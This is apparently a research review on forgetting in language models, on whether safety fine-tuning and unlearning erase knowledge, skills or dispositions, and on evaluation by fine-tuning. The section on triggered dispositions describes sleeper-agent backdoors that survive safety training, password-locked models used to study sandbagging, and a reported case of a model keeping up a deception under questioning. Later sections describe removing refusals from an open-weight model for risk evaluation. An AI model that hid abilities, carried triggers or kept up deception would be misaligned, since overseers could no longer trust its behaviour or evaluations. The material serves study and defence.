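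The early evidence on how model size affects forgetting in language models is harder to interpret, because two papers describe the same study, by Luo and colleagues, in opposite ways. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) says the study found that forgetting grows with model size, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites it as evidence that scale makes models more robust.

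Comparing forgetting across model sizes can mislead if every model trains on the same amount of new text. In one family of language models, Han and colleagues found that forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on old text, fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million weights to 0.1 at 12 billion. (A rise of 1 nat means the model typically gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability.) They attribute the low figure to the largest model seeing far fewer new tokens per weight, and call forgetting at scale "deferred rather than absent". When they trained a model of 410 million weights on 400 million tokens of code, ten times the original budget, its loss on old text rose by 1.27 nats.

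*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) adds that the effect of network size depends on the amount of feature learning, which is how much training changes the network's representations. Training that barely changes them is called lazy.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model easier to damage. They took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens was better than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was worse, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on standard benchmarks, which put it level with a copy pretrained on half as much text. A 7-billion-weight version showed no reversal at up to 3 trillion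 tokens, but by then it had seen only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

The saved copies came from one long run, so they also differed in their learning rate when pretraining stopped. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights, reducing the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more text a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on pretraining text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

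Pretraining keeps improving the model, but it also increases the damage that a given change to the weights will do, and past some point the added damage outweighs the improvement. The model learns nothing from noise, so the extra damage in the noise experiment cannot come from fitting new data. The experiment does not show whether information was lost, because noise can also damage the readout.

### Why large steps do more damage

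Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this fragility to the learning rates of both pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights on instruction data at several learning rates, and compared the results at equal training loss. The models fine-tuned at higher rates scored worse on six tests of general ability.

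The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the representations. They found the strongest directions of activity in a layer of the original model and of the fine-tuned model, then averaged the angles between the two sets. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles.

This happens because, as a step gets longer, its benefit to the new task levels off, while the angle by which it turns the representations keeps growing roughly in proportion to its length. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 1 unit and turns the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.5 units and turns them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 6 units then takes either six short steps, which turn the representations by 6 degrees in total, or four long steps, which turn them by 8 degrees.

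The same reasoning applies to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by

1 − ηh

If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started. Training at rate η therefore cannot settle in a region sharper than 2/η. In many networks, sharpness rises to about this limit and stays there. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and halving it doubles the limit. The finished model may then sit in a sharper region, where a fine-tuning step of a given size does more harm.

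Rofin and colleagues checked this with two models whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. They estimated sharpness from how much random noise changed the models' predictions. Sharpness stayed steady at first, then rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. In one model, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning and the shift in representations both jumped at the same point.

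They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Watts and colleagues tested the second half of the argument, that sharpness causes forgetting, by reducing sharpness directly. This reduced forgetting, and the benefit grew as they extended pretraining from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens. The evidence is weaker for the first half, that lowering the learning rate causes the sharpness. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were still more fragile. Longer runs also include more steps at low learning rates, though, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

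As with the layer of shuffled features, though, a large angle doesn't mean that the representations lost information.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports experiments in which two models were trained on facts about 200 fictitious authors. A small fixed learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models also learned much less. The paper's method sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the current training loss, so the training steps are small while the model is making large errors and larger once it has learned most of the material.

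| Training | Qwen3-4B: accuracy on new facts | Qwen3-4B: change on old benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: accuracy on new facts | Llama-3-8B: change on old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 points | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| Small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
| Rate adapted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 points | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

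The last row is strong evidence that these models did not have to lose old abilities to learn the new facts. Much of the loss under standard training came from how the optimiser reached the solution.

### When a model runs out of room

Once a model's finite capacity is full, it can store new information only by displacing old. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tried to separate this limit from the effects of optimisation. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, the 6-million-weight models in many of their experiments could hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

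To see whether a model could learn without forgetting, they first had to remove the avoidable forgetting, which they did with self-generated replay. Ordinary replay needs old data, and developers seldom publish a language model's pretraining text. But a language model is trained to produce text like the text it learned from, so it can supply a substitute. The researchers freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and give it only a marker that opens a document. They then let it write, drawing each token according to its own probabilities. While the model trains on the new data, they penalise it for changing its predictions on this text:

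L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

The weight λ sets how much the old predictions count. In the version that worked best, L_replay is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability that the frozen model gives to the next token y, and q(y) is the probability that the model in training gives it. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal for every token. If the frozen model gives two words 50% each and the model in training gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 nats.

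In a small test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but replaying examples it had generated itself prevented any forgetting. The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose pretraining data are not public. Fine-tuning it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but the KL penalty prevented almost all of the drop.

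Text from another model's pretraining set worked equally well with the KL penalty. But training the chat model to predict that text in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forced the model to learn another kind of text, while the KL penalty only preserved its existing predictions.

Fine-tuning with a penalty to protect old abilities revealed the limit of a model's capacity. Researchers pretrained two models of the same size, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with this penalty. The first improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve its Spanish only by losing English, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages. Under strong penalties, small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the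 target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

Learning rates mattered as well as capacity. Among models with the same loss on English, those pretrained at a high rate and fine-tuned at a low one forgot less, as Rofin and colleagues would predict, and this held with and without replay. Low rates needed proportionally more steps to reach the same result in Spanish. With replay, the researchers could use a high rate and avoid most of the forgetting it would otherwise have caused.

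Of these factors, a shortage of capacity gives the strongest reason to expect real erasure, because a full model can store new information only by overwriting old information. But the evidence is still indirect, because Marek and colleagues judged capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring what the models had stored. Most of their models were also small, with at most 46 million weights.

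### Reinforcement learning and distance from the original model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on a language model with 3 billion weights, which learned mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and on a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best results each method reached. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

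Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. In a small image network, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. The size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and the change in internal activity for 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

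Reinforcement learning tends to keep this distance small because it works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the original model gives one a probability of 40%, the other 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%. Rewarding either acceptable answer can eliminate the wrong ones while keeping the 4-to-1 ratio between the acceptable ones, which gives 80% and 20%. A supervised dataset that always uses the less likely answer pushes the model towards 0% and 100%. Both end states are accurate, but the KL divergence from the original model, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.69 nats in the first and 2.30 nats in the second.

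Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution nearest to the original model in this sense. The proof doesn't quite match their measurements, because the divergence that best predicted forgetting is weighted by the original model's probabilities rather than the trained model's. The version in the proof predicted forgetting nearly as well in the image network, at 93%.

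The researchers also tested the explanation by changing the supervised data. When they chose the labels in the image task to keep the KL divergence as small as possible, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. In the science task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning, so the advantage did not come from learning from bad answers. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. However, the tests measured only accuracy, and the researchers say they cannot explain why a larger divergence disrupts old knowledge.

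Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, searched the same 3-billion-weight model for its chemistry circuit, a set of attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text) that accounts for its answers to chemistry questions. The original circuit contained 297 heads, or 52% of the model's total. The circuit found after supervised fine-tuning included 52% of those 297 heads, and the one found after reinforcement learning included 68%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its old abilities, although its outputs had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The researchers conclude that the size of this change in outputs may not predict forgetting on its own.

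This conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues less directly than it appears to. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the KL divergence on tests of old abilities rather than on the new task. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they compared one stage of training with two. They identified the circuit using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so its survival is only indirect evidence about old skills.

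The overlaps are also less impressive when compared with chance. The supervised model's circuit contained 46% of all the heads, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original ones. For reinforcement learning, the chance figure is 51%. There is still a difference between overlaps of 52% and 68%. If the second stage brought original heads back into use, supervised training had not destroyed them. But this is only one model, and the search may pick different heads for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

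### Losses that an average hides

Most of these studies measure forgetting as a drop in average score, but the average can stay the same while a model loses some correct answers and gains others. Harmon and colleagues instead track each question, counting how many went from right to wrong after a stage of training and how many went from wrong to right.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction for luck, because a model that guesses right once may guess wrong the next time without having forgotten anything. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

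(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a and b are the accuracies before and after. The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers after it.

A model can get 700 questions right on a 1,000-question test with four options each, both before and after fine-tuning, even though 120 answers went from right to wrong and another 120 from wrong to right. In that case, the formula gives 30 losses due to chance (0.3/3 × 0.3 = 0.03), which leaves 90 questions, or 9% of the test, that the model could answer before and now can't.

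Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 pairs of models, before and after the kinds of training that developers use in practice. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, where moderate means 10% to 20% of questions, and larger models usually forgot less. Forgetting also varied by subject. Training base models to reason step by step led to large gains in mathematics and logic and little forgetting overall, but moderate losses in general knowledge and high losses on questions about culture.

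They did not separate reinforcement learning (RL) from supervised fine-tuning in their results on reasoning because the two behaved similarly. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that RL's advantage holds outside controlled comparisons, although these models also differed in their data and starting points.

Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt may be enough to recover some of the lost answers. One model specialised for mathematics appeared to forget a great deal, mainly because it no longer followed the prompt and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

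### Gentle training and unwanted abilities

Methods that protect useful skills can also protect harmful ones. A low learning rate leaves most representations close to where they were, whatever they represent. Self-generated replay can actively reinforce unwanted abilities, because the frozen model may generate the material a developer wants to remove, and the penalty then preserves the model's predictions on it. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model's outputs could likewise change how the model answers the training prompts but leave an unwanted ability intact on other prompts.

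If the results of experiments on abilities that developers wanted to keep also apply to dangerous knowledge, a developer who fine-tunes gently to avoid harming a model has less reason to expect the training to erase that knowledge. Harsher training would not solve the problem by itself, because it also damages useful skills.

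## What safety fine-tuning leaves in a model

Safety fine-tuning may aim to remove knowledge, a skill or a disposition. Knowledge is what a model can state, such as the properties of a toxin. A skill is something it can do with new material, such as finding flaws in a program it has never seen. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as answering dangerous questions instead of refusing them. A model that has learned to refuse may still have all the knowledge and skills it would need to comply.

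*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to typical inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to respond well. A prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested.

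### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied what fine-tuning does to an ability, using small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some without training, using Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. They trained others to count and locate letters in strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they took a model trained mostly to count the letter a and fine-tuned it to count only the letter b.

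The researchers put a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by making b appear exactly once more than a. A model could then get the right answer by counting a and adding 1:

output = g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1

Here f(x) is the number of a's in the string x, and g is the small change that fine-tuning adds, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. For a string with four a's and five b's, the wrapped ability gives the correct answer, 5. For a string with two a's and six b's, it gives 3.

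Models that had rarely counted b during pretraining behaved as if they had learned this wrapper, since they counted b well only when the shortcut held. To find the wrapper, the researchers deleted neurons from the models. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the models count a again, and it made them worse at counting b. This is better evidence that the old ability survived than a linear probe would provide, because deleting a few neurons is unlikely to create an ability to count.

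Using probes, the researchers could also still recover the number of a's from the models' internal activity. Probe accuracy fell only in models that had rarely practised counting b's and had been fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates. In the compiled models, the researchers could see that the network kept attending to the a's after learning to count b's, unless it was fine-tuned at a higher learning rate on data with no shortcut.

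Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had been trained to count b often enough in pretraining could count a accurately again after 100 to 1,000 steps, although they had since spent 10,000 steps learning to count b. Models that had rarely been trained to count b in pretraining took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model, which learned to count b first and a afterwards, took about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Relearning a therefore took about a third fewer steps than this for the models rarely trained on b, and over three quarters fewer for the others. The researchers report that the old ability may start to return within a few steps, but full recovery took much longer.

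In these experiments, the loss of the old ability was a side effect. To test deliberate removal, Jain and colleagues trained models to write simple English stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One combination of methods reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same share as in a model that had never been trained on any. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists.

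| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed at the higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed at the lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Twists never learned | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The equal starting points avoid the head start that complicated Zhou's measurements of savings. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. In the models that had once written twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

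The two learning rates were a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining, so the results apply to fine-tuning at low rates. Even then, fine-tuning at the higher rate sometimes did more than add a wrapper.

### Skills that random answers fail to remove

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove skills from a much larger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. For each of 21 tasks made of questions with two possible answers, they fine-tuned the model on correct answers and then on the same questions with random answers. Random answers follow no rule, so the model's best prediction on a new question is a probability of 50% for each answer. If the skill was gone, accuracy on new questions should have fallen to 50%.

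They measured how far it fell with a forget ratio:

forget ratio = (A_tuned − A_random) / (A_tuned − 0.5)

A_tuned is accuracy after training on correct answers, and A_random is accuracy after training on random ones. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on a task where guessing scores 50%, the ratio is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing.

The model learned to guess on its training questions, but the guessing carried over to new questions only in some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In science and everyday physics, the model kept answering new questions correctly, even when they closely resembled the training questions. In some tasks it remained more accurate than before any fine-tuning.

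The damage also spread to other tasks. After training on random answers to science questions, the model could still answer other science questions but began to guess when asked whether one sentence followed from another. Performance on many tasks fell more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task. A developer who used this method to remove a scientific skill could leave that skill intact and damage an unrelated one.

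Zhang and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The pattern was similar with 100 and 1,000 training examples, with reversed answers instead of random ones, and in two other language models. Difficulty didn't explain it either, because the model forgot a set of hard science questions more readily than an easier set. Tasks were somewhat easier to forget if the model had been less confident in its answers or had represented the questions similarly, but neither measure predicted which individual questions it would forget.

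Even when the model did no better than chance on new questions, a linear probe could distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The probe was also about as accurate on the original model, so it probably relied on information from pretraining. The model's 50% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that this information was erased, even if the model could no longer use it.

### Dispositions that wait for a trigger

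A disposition can be harder to test than a skill, because a model may act on it only in certain circumstances. In 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and then misbehaved. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this behaviour outlasted several kinds of safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

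A model that behaves well whenever the trigger is absent makes few errors on safety data that lack the trigger, so gradient descent may barely change its response to the trigger. Adversarial training might correct the model's response to prompts that resemble the trigger without affecting its response to the trigger itself.

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers planted the behaviour. A behaviour that emerges during ordinary training might depend on many features of a situation instead of one trigger, and safety training might affect it differently. It could also be easier or harder to detect.

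In a follow-up study, researchers at Anthropic found the planted behaviour surprisingly easy to detect. They asked the models whether they were doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and compared the internal activity that each answer produced. They used the difference to build a simple probe that predicted, from a model's activity on a new prompt, whether it was about to misbehave. The probe worked with several base models, triggers and training methods, and with two kinds of misbehaviour, insulting the user and writing insecure code. The models' activity represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently, but the researchers left open whether the same would be true of deception that arose naturally. If the prominence comes from the planting, the probe's success would not carry over to natural deception.

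Other evidence suggests that a behaviour planted by fine-tuning may be too easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to hide part of a skill, either from the start of training or by fine-tuning them after they had learned it. Bringing the skill out took two to four times as much data in the models that had hidden it from the start, but both kinds needed fairly little training.

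The survey also cites evidence of deception in a model that nobody built as a test case. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. The deception persisted within a conversation, which doesn't show that it would survive further training.

### The claim that models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation of why safety training is fragile. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because there is far more pretraining data than safety data.

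Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. With an ideal code, a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3. Better predictions therefore mean shorter files. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the smaller safety dataset and D₃ a small amount of new data. If c₁ and c₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the theorem states that

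dc₂/dl = Θ(k · dc₁/dl)

Here l is the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂, k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. As new data are added, compression of both older datasets gets worse, but about k times as fast for the safety data. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a change that adds 0.0001 bits per token on the pretraining data would add on the order of 1 bit per token on the safety data.

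Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with a larger dataset as a stiffer spring. The same force stretches a stiffer spring less.

The proof assumes that patterns in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of the theory. The theorem also assumes that the model is trained on all three datasets together, which seems just as important for the question of forgetting. Developers train on the datasets in sequence, which is what made McCloskey and Cohen's addition network forget. The theorem therefore can't establish that a model trained in sequence will drift back to its oldest data.

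In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a version of each model after each third of its training. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones. The training loss was lower when later versions imitated earlier ones in all 27 comparisons, though many of the gaps were tiny. For one model and dataset, the loss was 0.167 when the last version imitated the first and 0.235 when the first imitated the last. The text written by earlier versions may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained state.

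A second set of experiments tested what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They trained models to write positive film reviews or safe replies, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on the opposite kind of text. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores declined faster and ended up worse than those of models that had seen fewer. In every case the decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The initial decline was steeper in larger models (among models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in models pretrained on more text.

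These results fit the idea of elasticity, but they could have other explanations. The new examples taught the opposite behaviour, so the models may have been learning from them instead of returning to their pretrained behaviour. Larger models may also learn more from the same number of examples. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, which could explain the faster decline even without a pull towards pretrained behaviour. A stricter test would be to fine-tune the models on unrelated text and check whether their behaviour moved towards that of the original pretrained model.

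Whatever the mechanism, later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless.

### Why evaluators fine-tune a model before judging it

A model may score low on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them, refuses to use them, or needs a different prompt. It may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Evaluators can fine-tune a copy of the model on the task to see whether the score rises.

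Greenblatt and colleagues tested this method on models with a known hidden ability. They trained each model to perform as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the full performance without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving math problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

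For tasks that required long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. The recovery usually spread to other subjects, and could extend to abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. One example teaches a model very little about mathematics or programming, so most of the recovered ability must already have been there.

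Fine-tuning easily brought out these hidden skills, whereas safety training left the sleeper agents' hidden behaviour in place. These findings are compatible because an evaluator who trains a model on good answers corrects errors it makes on the training prompts, while a sleeper agent makes few errors to correct on prompts without the trigger.

The method was less reliable without good demonstrations. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, they did better than that model but often stayed well below their full ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem could get worse if models surpass the people who write the demonstrations.

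Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations if evaluators can recognise a good answer. It recovered most of the hidden performance when the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It did much worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated one that almost never found a solution, which left few correct answers for training to reward.

Hidden abilities in ordinary models may also be harder to find than those in the password-locked models. A password is a simple condition, and the researchers had trained the models to be especially good at the hidden tasks, which may have made those skills easier to bring out. They also didn't consider developers who try to make a model resist fine-tuning. As with held-out recovery, success is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one.

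Evaluators also fine-tune open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that an assessment of such a release should cover the ways someone could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for the larger model before releasing it. The researchers imagined an attacker who had expertise, money and good training tools but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then created unreleased internal versions with the refusals removed and with extra training in biology or cybersecurity.

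Removing the refusals left the model's general abilities largely intact, which is further evidence that refusal training had changed the model's willingness to answer more than its skills. The extra training raised the model's biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using a web browser. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one and lower on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

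The extra training did little to improve performance on cybersecurity tasks. The original model never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from poor use of time and tools, which specialised training did not fix. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the modified models did not reach the High threshold in either field.

That conclusion applies to one model and the methods available in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that further pretraining might have added dangerous knowledge. They also did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

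Evaluation by fine-tuning also can't always show whether an ability was already present or was taught by the fine-tuning itself. The difference may not matter when deciding whether to release the weights, since an attacker could benefit either way. It does matter when testing whether safety training erased an ability, which requires controls like the model in Jain and colleagues' experiment that had never been trained on a plot twist.

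Recovering an ability by modifying a model does not show that the unmodified model would use it. On a test of long answers about biological threats, the released version of OpenAI's model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The higher score measures what someone could make the model do. Evaluators have to test the unmodified model's behavior separately.

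## Whether unlearning methods remove knowledge or hide it

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, whereas training the model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place. The developer supplies a forget set, the data whose effects the method tries to remove, and usually a retain set, the data whose effects it tries to keep. Training a new model without the forget set would be the surest approach, but it costs far too much for a large language model, so unlearning methods alter the trained model.

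Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact standard for removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the model would have learned that instead and its weights would be slightly different. An unlearning method has removed the fact only if the final weights would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

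I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ and U(θ) are the model's weights before and after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. A model can answer every question wrongly and still fail this standard. If it always gave the year after the right one, it would score zero, but anyone who noticed the pattern could work out the right year from its answers.

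### How three unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Ordinary training raises the probability π(x) that the model gives to each text x in its data. Gradient ascent lowers it for texts in the forget set by minimising

L_GA = E[log π(x)]

where E is the average over the forget set. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a text's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss as much as cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million. The training therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and the changes can ruin its other abilities. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

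L_GD = −L_forget + α L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary training losses on the two sets, and α sets how much the retained material counts.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead weakens the push as it takes effect. It compares π(x) with π₀(x), the probability that the original model gave to the same text:

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x)))]

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly the push weakens. The slope of this loss points the same way as in gradient ascent, but for each text it has an extra factor of

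2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

where ρ is π(x)/π₀(x). At the start ρ is 1 and so is the factor, which makes the first step identical to gradient ascent. With β at 1, the factor drops to 0.2 once the text is a ninth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 once it is a ninety-ninth as probable.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activity. For text in the forget set, it minimises

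L_RMU = E[Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

The sum runs over the tokens t in a text, h(t) is the representation of a token in a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far the representation should move along u. Another term keeps the representations of harmless text close to what they were. If the training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal for every token of a text about, say, a dangerous virus.

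None of these losses measures whether information has left the weights, because each one falls whether training erases the facts or only blocks the model from retrieving them. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports evidence of blocking. Its experiments, which restored some of the original weights and transplanted internal activity between models, traced most of the apparent forgetting to the final layer, where unlearning had changed how the model retrieves knowledge.

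Linear probes are a poor test of RMU in particular. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models score badly, although people have extracted the supposedly removed knowledge with carefully written prompts. RMU scrambles the activations that a probe measures, but the facts may survive in weights that it doesn't measure.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger therefore tested whether retraining a model on some unlearned facts would also bring back others. They applied an unlearning method to facts that Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrained the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on another 157. The model could hardly work out the 157 from the 628, because knowing the dates of some events is little help in guessing the exact year of another.

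They ran the same test on MMLU questions, grouped into subjects with little in common, and on questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as multiple-choice questions, because a method that suppresses only one format has not removed the fact. Their measure was

recovery rate = A_unlearned / A_original

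where both terms are accuracies on the held-out facts, one for the unlearned model and one for the original model, after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

This ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on questions with four options and the unlearned one recovers to 52.8%, or 88% of the original score. Guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 27.8 of the 35 points that reflect knowledge, or 79%. Most of the facts were still in the weights by either measure.

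Deeb and Roger increased the strength of the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. The need to protect other knowledge therefore can't explain why RMU failed to remove these facts.

The researchers also checked that the test can detect facts a model is known to contain. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

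An unlearning method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might still pass the test, so a low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were gone. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because practising one part of the skill teaches the others.

### Why newly taught facts are easier to remove

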